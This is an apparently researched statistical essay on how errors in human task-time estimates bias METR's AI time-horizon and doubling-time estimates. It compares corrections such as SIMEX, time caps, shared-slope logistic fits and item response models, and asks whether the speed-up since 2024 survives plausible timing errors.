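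The test shows that adding more random error to the recorded times would do little harm, but it doesn't remove the error already in them. In the earlier illustrative suite, random error already makes a true doubling time of 200 days look like 189. Adding more errors of the same size lowers the reliability ratio from 0.95 to 0.90 and the measured doubling time to 180 days. The noisier results are further from the truth than the original one, so averaging them would make the estimate worse.

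A bias of this size would also be hard to see in a forecast date. From o3's horizon of 110 minutes, a one-month horizon is 6.5 doublings away, or 1,347 days at the published doubling time of 207 days. In the illustrative suite, the extra noise would raise o3's horizon to about 125 minutes and shorten the doubling time to 197 days, bringing the date forward by 103 days. That shift is small compared with Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the date, which is about two years wide.

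The test has other limits:

- Kwa and colleagues ran it on TH1, where about one task in eight had an estimated time and the best system's horizon was under two hours. TH1.1 has a much larger share of estimates, and its best systems have horizons close to its longest tasks.
- They based the random factors on baselines. Researcher estimates have larger errors, so the test probably added too little noise to the tasks that rely on them.
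- The factors were independent from task to task. A tendency to overestimate all long tasks would not show up.

Kwa and colleagues also replaced the average baseline with the fastest or slowest one, using only tasks with at least two baselines. They report that their results were largely robust to these and other changes in method. This is expected under the log-normal model. With three baselines and a standard deviation of 0.78, the fastest is typically 0.85 standard deviations below the average, or a factor of e^(−0.66) = 0.52. The slowest is longer than the average by a factor of 1.9. If most tasks have a similar number of baselines, the change acts much like a uniform bias, which roughly halves or doubles the horizons and doesn't affect the doubling time. This is a good check on how the choice of baseline affects the horizons, but it leaves out every task that has only an estimated time.

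### Capping the longest times

Another test is to shorten the longest recorded times, which are probably too long. In its March 2026 note, METR capped all task times at eight hours and refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10 to 15%. Those of older systems changed less, as did the 80% horizons.

METR chose eight hours because it had good reason to think that several tasks really do take at least that long. The cap therefore shortens some correct times, and would lower horizons even if every recorded time were exact. Suppose a system has a true horizon of 12 hours and a curve slope of 0.8. It passes 58% of eight-hour tasks, 44% of 16-hour tasks and 36% of 24-hour tasks. If the suite has equal numbers of each, the cap records them all as eight-hour tasks, with an average pass rate of 46%. The system then seems to fail most eight-hour tasks, when it actually passes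 58% of them. The shorter tasks limit how far the fitted curve can move, but some of METR's 10 to 15% must come from this effect.

METR was somewhat reassured that a few horizons stayed above eight hours after the cap. If those horizons had come from gross overestimates of how long the long tasks take, the cap should have lowered them further. I give this only moderate weight because, after the cap, a horizon above eight hours is longer than every task in the data and depends on the shape of the logistic curve.

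That makes it weaker evidence than a pass rate on tasks that people have actually timed.

A cap also leaves many errors uncorrected. A task recorded at six hours that really takes two stays at six, and an underestimated time stays too low. The cap treats good and bad timings alike, cutting 16 hours to eight whether the time was carefully measured or roughly guessed.

*Regression calibration* avoids the last problem by replacing each recorded time with the typical true time of tasks recorded at that length. In the illustrative suite, a researcher estimate of 16 hours would become 9.7 hours, as before, but a 16-hour average of three baselines would become 14.5 hours because it is more reliable. The method needs a figure for the size of each error, and it makes estimates too short if their errors are Berkson rather than classical.

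METR did not report how the cap affects the doubling time, but the effect is probably small. The horizon doubles 6.5 times from the older GPT-4 version to Opus 4.5. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 10 to 15% removes 0.15 to 0.23 doublings, which lengthens the doubling time between those two systems by 2 to 4%.

### SIMEX: adding noise in order to subtract it

Adding noise to the human task times makes the result less accurate, but it also shows how much the result changes as noise increases. SIMEX uses that relationship to extrapolate back to an estimate of the result without noise. METR's version has five steps.

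1. Give each task an error variance on the log scale. METR used 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines, 1.05² for a researcher estimate and zero for SWAA tasks.
2. Choose a noise multiplier, λ. (METR's symbol is the same as the one for the reliability ratio, but here it means only the amount of added noise.) Multiply each recorded time by a random log-normal factor whose log has a variance of λ times the task's error variance.
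3. Make 200 noised datasets in this way for each value of λ, and fit the system's horizon on each.
4. Fit the curve noised horizon / observed horizon = e^(gλ), where g measures how fast the horizon grows as noise increases.
5. Set λ to −1, which gives a corrected horizon of observed horizon × e^(−g).

The recorded times already contain one unit of error variance, so a dataset with multiplier λ contains 1 + λ units, which is zero when λ is −1. Noise can't have negative variance, so the last step has to be an extrapolation.

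The displacement formula for random error supports METR's choice of an exponential curve. According to that formula, a horizon's distance from the centre of the suite, in logs, grows by a factor of

1 + (1 + λ) × V_error/V_true

This is a straight line in λ. If the log of the horizon is linear in λ, the horizon itself is exponential in λ. The next table shows the pattern for the illustrative suite, using a system with a true horizon of eight hours and a trend with a true doubling time of 200 days.

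| Noise multiplier λ | Total error variance | Fitted horizon | Fitted doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 15.3 hours | 171 days | 2.129 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 12.3 hours | 180 days | 2.028 |
| 0 (times as recorded) | 0.5 | 9.9 hours | 189 days | 1.926 |
| −1 (no error) | 0 | 8.0 hours | 200 days | 1.825 |

From λ = 0 to λ = 1, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.24. Dividing 9.9 by 1.24 gives 8.0 hours, the true value. The correction will be less exact on real data, because METR's task times don't follow a normal distribution and their errors differ in size.

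### What SIMEX did to the horizons

METR found that SIMEX lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This corresponds to a g of 0.45, so doubling the error variance would lengthen the fitted horizon by 57%, to almost 19 hours.

METR repeated the correction with other success curves. One caps predicted success at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task distorts the fit less. Another gives all systems the same slope. Others use a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, and LOESS, which fits a separate line around each task length without assuming an overall shape.

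| Success curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |
| LOESS | No result | | 1 h 23 min | +23% |

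The shared slope makes such a difference because noise can no longer flatten Opus 4.6's curve separately from the other systems' curves. With the slope nearly fixed, the horizon depends mainly on the system's overall pass rate, and adding noise to the task times doesn't change that rate.

The corrected 50% horizons also agree with each other better than the uncorrected ones. The four uncorrected values, worked out from the percentages, range from about 8.4 to 12 hours, and the corrected ones from 6.8 to 7.9. This suggests that much of the disagreement between the curves came from how they respond to noise. All four corrections use the same tasks and the same assumed errors, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that seven or eight hours is right. With only the private tasks, the four curves give corrected horizons of 5.2 to 5.6 hours, so the choice of tasks affects the corrected horizon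 more than the choice of curve does.

For systems before Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changed the 50% horizons. Their 80% horizons mostly rose, as the theory of attenuation predicts.

### How far to trust the correction

METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. When it added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95% of Opus 4.6's fitted horizons ranged from 12 hours (no change) to 30 hours (a 150% increase). The real data contain just one set of errors, and nobody knows whether they happened to have a large effect or none. Overall, METR judges that timing noise could have raised the 50% horizons of frontier systems by a factor of up to 2.5, so correcting for it would lower them by 0 to 60%. For the 80% horizons, it could not rule out a rise of up to 50%.

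The answer also depends on the assumed size of the errors. If the true error variance is half what METR assumed, the extrapolation should stop at λ = −0.5, and Opus 4.6's horizon becomes 9.6 hours. If it is 1.5 times what METR assumed, the extrapolation should stop at λ = −1.5, and the horizon becomes 6.1 hours. Any Berkson error in the researcher estimates would also make SIMEX correct too much, because METR's version treats all the error as classical.

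On some noised datasets, the success rate fitted by LOESS never fell below 50%, so there was no horizon to record. Leaving those datasets out would make the effect of noise look too small, because they are the ones in which the system looks strongest. METR's standard method avoids this failure because a logistic curve with a falling slope always crosses 50% somewhere. But the crossing may lie far beyond the longest task, where there are no data to check it.

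### Applying the correction to the doubling time

METR's March 2026 note corrects horizons but not doubling times. The update log on METR's results page lists that month's regularization fix but, through May, no correction for timing errors. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are well measured and don't challenge the growth trend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on LessWrong, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. It warns that its intervals are too narrow because it treats human times as known. Korenblit added timing errors to a model of the trend in a forum comment, but the comment doesn't give doubling times with and without the correction.

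METR's corrected horizons allow a rough guess at the corrected doubling time. Suppose 11 leading systems came out at even intervals over three years, with a doubling time of 131 days. The covariance rule gives a doubling time of 136 days if the correction lowers only the newest system's horizon by 36%, and 143 days if it lowers the newest three by 36% each. Both are within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days.

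A proper correction would apply SIMEX to the whole calculation:

1. Choose several noise multipliers, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
2. For each multiplier, draw one random factor per task and multiply the recorded time by it.
3. Refit the horizons of all the systems, using this one set of task times for every system.
4. Fit the trend line to the new horizons and note its slope in doublings per year.
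5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times and average the slopes for each multiplier.
6. Extrapolate the averages to λ = −1 and convert the result to a doubling time.

The extrapolation should use doublings per year, because these change linearly with λ. In the illustrative suite, the values are 1.926 with the recorded times and 2.028 with λ = 1. One equal step back gives 1.825 doublings per year, or 200 days, which is exactly right. Extrapolating the doubling times instead gives 199 days. The gap grows when errors are large, and in the suite with half the spread, this second method gives 189 days.

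An alternative to extrapolating is to draw a plausible true time for each task, refit everything and average the results. The draws must take account of which tasks the AI systems passed as well as the recorded times, which requires a full statistical model. If the draws depend only on the recorded times, they will have the right spread, but each will still differ at random from the task's true time, so the success curves will stay too flat.

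### Why every system needs the same draw

Each task has one true time, so a draw that changes a 12-hour task to six hours must apply to both GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If each system had its own draw, the same task could count as a six-hour task for one and a 24-hour task for another, which no real timing error could cause.

The mistake can make the trend look either less or more certain than it is. The next table shows the range of doubling times within one standard deviation of the trend slope for the four invented systems released 200 days apart, whose doubling time is 188 days. The table assumes that timing errors shift a log horizon with a standard deviation of 0.3.

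| Horizons that the errors affect | Same draw for every system | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| All four, by the same factor | 188 days | 159 to 230 days |
| Only the newest two, by the same factor | 162 to 224 days | 166 to 216 days |

In the first row, a shared error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but separate draws turn that error into false scatter. In the second row, the two newest systems depend on the same long tasks, so errors in those tasks' times move both horizons in the same direction and tilt the line. Separate draws let the two systems' errors partly cancel, which makes the range too narrow.

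The same applies to METR's bootstrap, which METR runs separately for each system. That is fine for an interval around a single horizon, but an interval for the trend should use the same redrawn tasks for all systems.

Some errors are also shared between tasks. If staff estimated a family of tasks by comparing them with one measured task, an error in that measurement affects all the estimates. The analyst could then draw one random error factor for the family and a smaller one for each task, keeping the total variance the same.

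To get an interval as well as a corrected value, the analyst can run the whole procedure inside the bootstrap, redrawing the families, tasks and attempts and repeating the six steps in each round. A single correction with 14 systems, four noise multipliers and 200 draws needs 11,200 fits. Cutting the draws to 20 and repeating the correction for 1,000 bootstrap rounds needs about 1.1 million. This is a lot of computing, but not an unreasonable amount, given that METR already runs around 300,000 fits to reproduce its results.

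Before using the procedure on real data, the analyst should try it on invented tasks with known true times. If the invented data has a doubling time of 200 days and the procedure can't recover it, there is little reason to trust its estimate from METR's data. METR has said it hopes to use simulations to study the noise in its task times.

### Adding a length-dependent error

SIMEX corrects only for random error. If the recorded times for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, that bias remains, so the analyst has to adjust the times first and then rerun the six steps.

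For a power-law error, the true doubling time is the recorded one multiplied by 1 + γ. The 196 days that METR reports for the trend since 2019 would become 216 if γ is 0.1 and 176 if γ is −0.1. There is no such simple formula for an error that affects only tasks above eight hours whose times were estimated. A reasonable test would divide those times by 1.5 in one scenario and multiply them by 1.5 in another, leaving all other times unchanged.

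Each scenario should have its own doubling time and interval. Random errors can be drawn from a distribution because repeated baselines show how large they are, but no comparable data exist for the bias in the longest tasks. An interval that combined the scenarios would therefore depend mostly on how likely the analyst thought each one was.

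## Fitting models that allow for uncertain task times

SIMEX corrects the result of a fit that treats every recorded time as exact. An analyst can instead change the model so that a wrong time affects the fit less. The smallest change is to give all systems the same curve slope. Larger changes use the AI results to estimate how hard each task is.

### One curve slope for every system

METR's standard fit gives each system its own curve slope. In its March 2026 note, METR also tried shrinking the slopes towards their average. Stronger shrinkage gave better predictions, so METR moved to a single slope for every system.

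METR tested the predictions by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting a system's curve to the rest and predicting the system's results on the missing family. The logistic with a shared slope had the smallest errors of all the curves METR tried, by both squared error and likelihood. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 scores, and the shared slope beat METR's standard fit on 11. Estimating each system's slope separately seems to add more noise than information, because that slope can depend heavily on a few odd results, such as failures on very easy tasks.

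The shared slope also makes a horizon less sensitive to timing errors. Once β is fixed, the best h for a system is the one that satisfies

sum over tasks of w × (pass rate − p) = 0

where w is the task's family weight and p is the predicted success probability. The predicted number of passes therefore has to match the actual number, after weighting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls the same property of a related model the sufficiency of sum scores. If the recorded times contain small errors, the equation gives

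error in log h ≈ weighted average of the errors in log time

with weights of w × p × (1 − p). Independent errors mostly cancel in an average over many tasks. If β is free, the errors also flatten the curve, and this can push the 50% crossing much further out.

A system with a true horizon of 16 hours and β = 0.8 would pass 94% of its attempts at a 30-minute task, 84% at a two-hour task and 64% at an eight-hour task. Suppose the 30-minute task is recorded as taking 15 minutes and the eight-hour task as taking 16 hours, so the two errors are equal and opposite on a log scale.

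| Fit | Curve slope | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| True times | 0.80 | 16 hours |
| Recorded times, slope fixed | 0.80 | 23 hours |
| Recorded times, slope free | 0.53 | 45 hours |

A shared slope is still estimated from the data, so random error flattens it too. In the idealised suite with normally distributed log times, the error would flatten every system's curve equally, and sharing the slope would not help. Sharing probably helps with METR's data because weaker systems also influence the slope, and their results depend more on short tasks, which have more accurate times. This would explain why SIMEX lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon so little with a shared slope.

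Using a shared slope adds the assumption that all systems' success curves are equally steep. If the strongest systems really have flatter curves than the others, a shared slope underestimates their 50% horizons.

### Learning difficulty from the AI results

Both of these fits still set a task's difficulty equal to its log recorded time. Item response theory estimates the difficulty from the results instead. Its *two-parameter model* is

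log odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

Each system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a *discrimination* (a), which measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. In the simpler *Rasch model*, every task has the same discrimination.

Abilities and difficulties have no natural unit, so a second equation links them to human time:

difficulty = f(log recorded time) + residual

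The function f gives the typical difficulty of tasks of each length, and the residual is the difference between a task's actual difficulty and the typical difficulty for its length. The horizon is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of typical difficulty.

If a task is wrongly recorded as taking six hours but nearly every system passes it, an item response model can give the task a low difficulty and a large negative residual. The wrong time then has much less effect on the estimated abilities.

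The timing error re-enters when the analyst converts abilities into hours, because f is a regression on recorded times. Random error multiplies the slope of f by roughly the reliability ratio, λ, so inverting f spreads the horizons apart by a factor of roughly 1/λ. Item response theory gives better estimates of ability, but it removes the bias in the horizons and the doubling time only if the model also includes the timing error.

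### Nguyen and Fithian's two models

Nguyen and Fithian used these ideas in their October 2026 analysis of METR's data, comparing two new models with the shared-slope logistic.

| Model | How difficulty depends on recorded time | Can tasks of the same length differ in difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-slope logistic | Straight line in log time | No |
| Model 1 | Flexible rising curve | No |
| Model 2 | Flexible rising curve | Yes, by task family and by task |

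The flexible curve is a *monotone spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never fall. All 26 systems share it. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline to each system and found no improvement, probably because each spline had too little data.

Model 2 is a full item response model in which the spread of the residuals can vary with task length. It also accounts for the tendency of a system's repeated attempts at the same task to have the same outcome. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeed or all fail, whereas only about 60% would if attempts were independent. Model 2 therefore gives less weight to extra attempts, since they mostly repeat the first result.

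Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the fifth, until they had predicted all five. They scored the predictions in four ways:

- the log score, which punishes confident mistakes heavily
- the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probability
- a score for the 50% horizon alone
- a score for the 80% horizon alone

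They calculated each with three task weightings, giving 12 scores. Both new models did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest systems, all three models give almost the same success curves, so the new models don't show how much errors in the longest task times have raised recent horizons.

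The gain for the middle group comes from the nearly flat stretch of the difficulty curve between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line through this stretch misestimates the success rates on either side. Some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

Both new models treat the human times as accurate, so timing noise may still contribute to the flat stretch. Suppose a group of tasks all have true times of about eight minutes and are equally hard. With two baselines each, 80% of their recorded times would lie between 4 and 16 minutes. With one baseline each, the range would be 3 to 22 minutes. A curve fitted to these tasks would be flat across most of the range, even though difficulty rises steadily with true time. Noise can only explain the flat stretch this way if few other tasks have true times in the same range. Refitting the curve to tasks with three or more baselines would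 be a simple check, because a flat stretch caused by noise should shrink.

After rescaling, the abilities from Model 2 closely match METR's log horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of how AI ability has grown even if its hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that, if f does bend, METR's numbers are better described as abilities than as time horizons. But abilities have no unit, so they have no doubling time. Calculating one requires converting abilities into hours, and that conversion depends on the human times.

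### Two reasons for a residual

A task can have a large residual because its recorded time is wrong, or because the time is right and the task is unusually hard or easy for AI. To see how the two combine, measure difficulty in units of log time and write

difficulty = log(true time) + g

where g is the genuine difference between the task and others that take people equally long. If log(recorded time) = log(true time) + e, then

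difficulty = log(recorded time) + (g − e)

The AI results depend on g and e only through the bracket, g − e. If g and e are independent, the variance of the bracket is the sum of their variances, so the AI results alone cannot determine how large each variance is.

The LessWrong reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty is equivalent to making a task about 4.7 times longer. The natural log of 4.7 is 1.55, which suggests a total variance of about 1.55², or 2.4. The next table shows three ways to divide this total for a task that has a recorded time of six hours but is as hard for AI systems as a typical one-hour task. For simplicity, it assumes that log true times scatter evenly around log recorded times.

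| Assumed variance of the timing error | Share of the residual due to timing | Best guess of the true time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (about METR's figure for two baselines) | 13% | 4.8 hours |
| 1.1 (METR's figure for a researcher estimate) | 46% | 2.6 hours |
| 2.0 | 83% | 1.4 hours |

All three rows fit the AI results equally well. With one recorded time per task, the choice between them has to come from the *prior*, which is what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. In a reply to comments on the reanalysis, its author acknowledged that he could have added a log-normal error to the public times, but that with one time per task the results would be "very prior-driven".

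*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point in a more general setting. Without assumptions about the shape of the curves, recorded times and AI results cannot determine the variance of the timing error, so it must come from another source. Zhao adds that SIMEX can't show whether the error is classical or Berkson, because added noise can move the results in the same direction in both cases.

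Repeated baselines would supply the missing figure. When several people attempt the same task, its difficulty for AI doesn't change, so their times differ only because of timing error. The analyst can estimate the variance of that error and subtract it from the total variance to get the variance of g.

More baselines can also explain a single residual. If five more people attempt the task in the table and their times average about an hour, the recorded time was wrong, whereas an average of about six hours would mean the task is unusually easy for AI. The average of five baselines has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.6 of the true time, so it would usually distinguish one hour from six. Running the AI systems more often would not help, because it only makes the estimate of g − e more precise.

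METR's public repository has the individual baseline times, not just their averages. Korenblit used these times to add timing errors to the reanalysis and found that a Student's t distribution fits their heavy tails better than a log-normal does. He commented that increasing the assumed standard deviation of researcher estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 "doesn't change a lot". This is mildly reassuring, but a forum comment without published horizons is weak evidence.

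Baselines for some tasks can't be used to measure the errors in other tasks' times, and tasks with researcher estimates may behave differently. Zhao measured how much a system's horizon shrinks when the system has to pass a task twice instead of once. On TH1.1, the typical reduction was a factor of about 1.7 for tasks with baselines and 2.0 for tasks with estimates. Classical error in the estimates would produce a gap in this direction, but so could a different mix of tasks, and Zhao could not tell which was responsible. The two figures also cover different sets of systems, and the work is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

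### The Bayesian reanalysis

The LessWrong reanalysis (February 2026) estimates the systems' abilities and their trend in one step. It uses the two-parameter model, with each task's difficulty set to a linear function of log time plus a random residual. Each system's ability depends on its release date, plus a random residual.

The author tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line means a constant doubling time, a quadratic means the doubling time keeps shrinking, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts. The 50% horizon would reach 125 years in July 2032 under the straight line, in December 2029 under the quadratic, and almost never under the saturating curve.

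Better timings would not identify the right shape, because the four curves agree closely over the period with data and separate mainly after it.

The post's other main claim was that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. This depends on two meanings of an 80% horizon:

- The *typical* horizon is the length at which a system passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time.
- The *marginal* horizon is the length at which its average success rate is 80% across all tasks of that length, including unusually hard and easy ones.

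At 50%, the typical and marginal horizons are equal. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The author argued that the marginal horizon is the useful one because a user doesn't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard for AI.

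The next table gives the average forecast date at which each horizon reaches one month of human work.

| Shape of growth | 50% horizon | Typical 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |

Switching from typical to marginal delays the date by 11 to 20 months. The effect is much like that of a uniform bias.

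The post originally described METR's 80% horizons as typical. A METR researcher replied that they are closer to marginal. METR fits its curve to every attempt at both hard and easy tasks of a given length, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. A typical horizon would require the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, which METR never calculates. The author conceded that his description was wrong but doubted that METR's figures were truly marginal either.

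Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target. But in his Bayesian model, the 80% horizons of recent leading systems were about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter as in the reanalysis. He suspected that timing error explained the difference. The reanalysis uses one spread of residuals for all tasks, so it treats errors in researchers' time estimates as real variation in difficulty, whereas Barry calculated the horizons using only tasks with baselines.

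The probit model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If V is the variance of residuals in log time, then

log marginal 80% horizon = log h − 0.84 × √(1/b² + V)

Take a system with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 1 for tasks of average difficulty. Its typical 80% horizon, calculated with no residuals, is 52 minutes. Suppose the total variance is 2.4, of which 1.1 is error in the researcher estimates. The correct marginal 80% horizon uses only the remaining 1.3 and is 34 minutes. Using all 2.4 gives 25 minutes, which is about a quarter too short.

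So Barry's explanation gets the direction right, but this simple model produces a much smaller gap than the one between 21 minutes and 0.8. The two-parameter model also lets tasks differ in discrimination. On a task with very low discrimination, even a strong system can't reach a high success rate, and a few such tasks could lower the average a lot. That may account for much of the gap, though nobody in the discussion tested it.

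### Predicting human times from AI results

If AI difficulty follows human time closely, an analyst could predict the time for a task that nobody has timed. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do this in three steps:

1. Fit the two-parameter model to AI results from METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks.
2. Using METR's tasks only, fit a straight line that predicts log human time from difficulty.
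3. Use the line to predict human times for the other benchmarks.

On METR's tasks, the line explains 81% of the variance in log human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues checked the predictions against two benchmarks that have their own human times. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose with the annotators' time bands and matched them better than estimates from two leading language models did. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the time in which the first human team solved the challenge. But the predictions explained only 45% of the variance on Cybench, and the test left out every task that no AI system had solved. The omitted tasks are probably among the hardest, and METR most needs better times for long tasks that AI systems can't yet do.

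Liu and colleagues also used the method to estimate the growth of AI horizons, and found that they double about every six months. They describe this as independent support for METR's result. The AI results on the other benchmarks are new evidence, but the conversion into hours is not. For a system of a given ability,

log horizon = intercept + slope × ability

where METR's human times determine both the intercept and the slope. If a length-dependent bias stretches METR's times by a power of 1.1, the slope is 1.1 times too steep, and the doubling time is too short by the same factor as in METR's own trend.

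The circularity would be worse if METR replaced human times with predicted ones. Suppose a new set of tasks takes people eight hours, but AI systems succeed on them as often as on METR's one-hour tasks. BRIDGE would predict a time of about one hour for them. A system that passes half of them would then get a one-hour horizon, although its horizon on these tasks should be eight hours. The success curve would look unusually clean, because tasks with high AI success rates would always count as short. The horizon would no longer show how AI performance relates to human working time, which is its purpose.

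The direction of the regression also affects the doubling time. Liu and colleagues predict log time from difficulty, so genuine differences in difficulty, which are on the horizontal axis, flatten the line, while timing errors, which are on the vertical axis, don't. Predicting difficulty from log time and then inverting the fitted line would make the slope 1/0.81, or 1.23, times steeper, which would shorten the doubling time from six months to 4.9 with the same data. BRIDGE's line is the right one for estimating how long a task takes people, but METR's horizon requires the other line because it is defined by how often a system succeeds on tasks of a given length.

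Predicted times could still help METR decide which tasks to time again. A task recorded at 12 hours but predicted to take one hour is a good candidate for more baselines. METR would also need to retime a random sample of the other tasks, because correcting only the times that disagree with the AI results would make the times and results agree more closely than they should.

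## Whether the acceleration since 2024 survives timing errors

Timing errors could explain part of the speed-up that METR reports since 2024, but explaining all of it would require a much larger error than anyone has found in METR's task times. The exact pace is less certain than the speed-up itself, because plausible corrections lengthen the doubling time of about 108 days by 11 to 25 days.

### The reported speed-up

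In its January 2026 release of TH1.1, METR gives doubling times for three overlapping periods. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Systems released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Yearly growth on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | × 6.9 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | × 17 |

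The 196-day doubling time already includes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, so comparing it with 89 days understates how much the pace changed. But starting in 2024 makes the recent pace look faster, because horizons grew little in the year before. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, six doublings above GPT-4o. Using only the first and last systems, the doubling time is 93 days starting from GPT-4o and 151 days starting from GPT-4.

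METR's original report suggested that horizon growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. The TH1.1 trend includes 11 leading systems. Its doubling time since 2024 is 20 days shorter than TH1's, mainly because METR changed the tasks.

METR updated its chart again in November 2026, in the report by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and cites The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the January figures for 2023 and 2024. The figure is second-hand and may still depend on guessed times for the longest tasks.

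### A wide range protects the long-run trend

In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa expects errors related to task length to have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the longest tasks take humans about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. His colleague Tom Cunningham objects that errors in the estimates for long tasks could still distort the measured speed-up in 2025.

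Both can be right, because the long-run trend covers about 13 doublings and the recent one only about six. Suppose a system's true horizon grows from 30 minutes to 8 hours in 444 days, which is four doublings of 111 days each. If the half-hour tasks are timed correctly but the eight-hour tasks are recorded as 16 hours, the horizon seems to double five times in the same period. The doubling time then seems to be 89 days, the same as METR's figure since 2024.

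The next table shows both trends with errors of several sizes applied. The long-run trend goes from GPT-2's two-second horizon to Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, and the recent trend has six recorded doublings.

| Recorded times of the longest tasks, relative to the shortest | True long-run doubling time (recorded: 196 days) | True recent doubling time (recorded: 89 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as they should be | 182 days | 76 days |
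| 1.25 times too long | 201 days | 94 days |
| 2 times too long | 212 days | 107 days |
| 4 times too long | 231 days | 134 days |

A fourfold error lengthens the long-run doubling time by 18% and the recent one by half.

The recent trend also depends on few tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original data, although the leading systems' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours. The two-to-four-hour group had six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, so one badly mistimed task could noticeably shift the success curve.

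In reply, a METR employee fitted a straight line instead of the logistic curve and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length, which gave wider intervals but a similar trend. These checks show that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve. Both checks used the same recorded times, so they can't rule out a timing error.

### How large the error would have to be

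A timing error that shortens the old and new doubling times by the same factor, as a power-law bias does, can't create an acceleration. The pace since 2024 would still be 2.2 times the long-run pace. To make steady progress look like an acceleration, the error has to grow faster among long tasks than among short ones.

At 89 days each, six recorded doublings take 534 days. If horizons had kept to the long-run pace of 196 days, they would have doubled only 2.7 times in that period, and the other 3.3 doublings would be spurious. An error that grows by a factor of c adds log₂(c) doublings, so

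c = 2^3.3 ≈ 10

If the five-minute tasks were timed correctly, tasks recorded at 320 minutes would have to take people only about 33 minutes.

The break-even error depends on which pace counts as "no acceleration":

| True doubling time since 2024 | True doublings in 534 days | Spurious doublings | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 days (METR's figure since 2023) | 4.1 | 1.9 | × 3.8 |
| 196 days (METR's figure since 2019) | 2.7 | 3.3 | × 9.7 |
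| 265 days (GPT-2 to GPT-4o) | 2.0 | 4.0 | × 16 |

The last row is the fairest test of a change in 2024, because it leaves the recent data out of the comparison. Its doubling time of 265 days is rough, because it uses only two systems, GPT-2 at two seconds and GPT-4o at about five minutes.

The first row covers a weaker claim, that progress sped up again after 2023. The evidence for it is weak even before allowing for timing errors, because the reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that a constant doubling time of about 4.3 months (131 days) fits about as well as a shrinking one.

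Random errors in the estimates are far too small to produce a tenfold average error. Averaged over the 26 long tasks that have only estimates, independent errors of the size METR measured would have a standard deviation of 1.05/√26 = 0.21 natural log units, or a factor of 1.2. A tenfold average error would be 11 standard deviations from zero. Even if the estimates formed only five independent groups, the standard deviation would be a factor of 1.6, and a tenfold error would be almost five standard deviations from zero.

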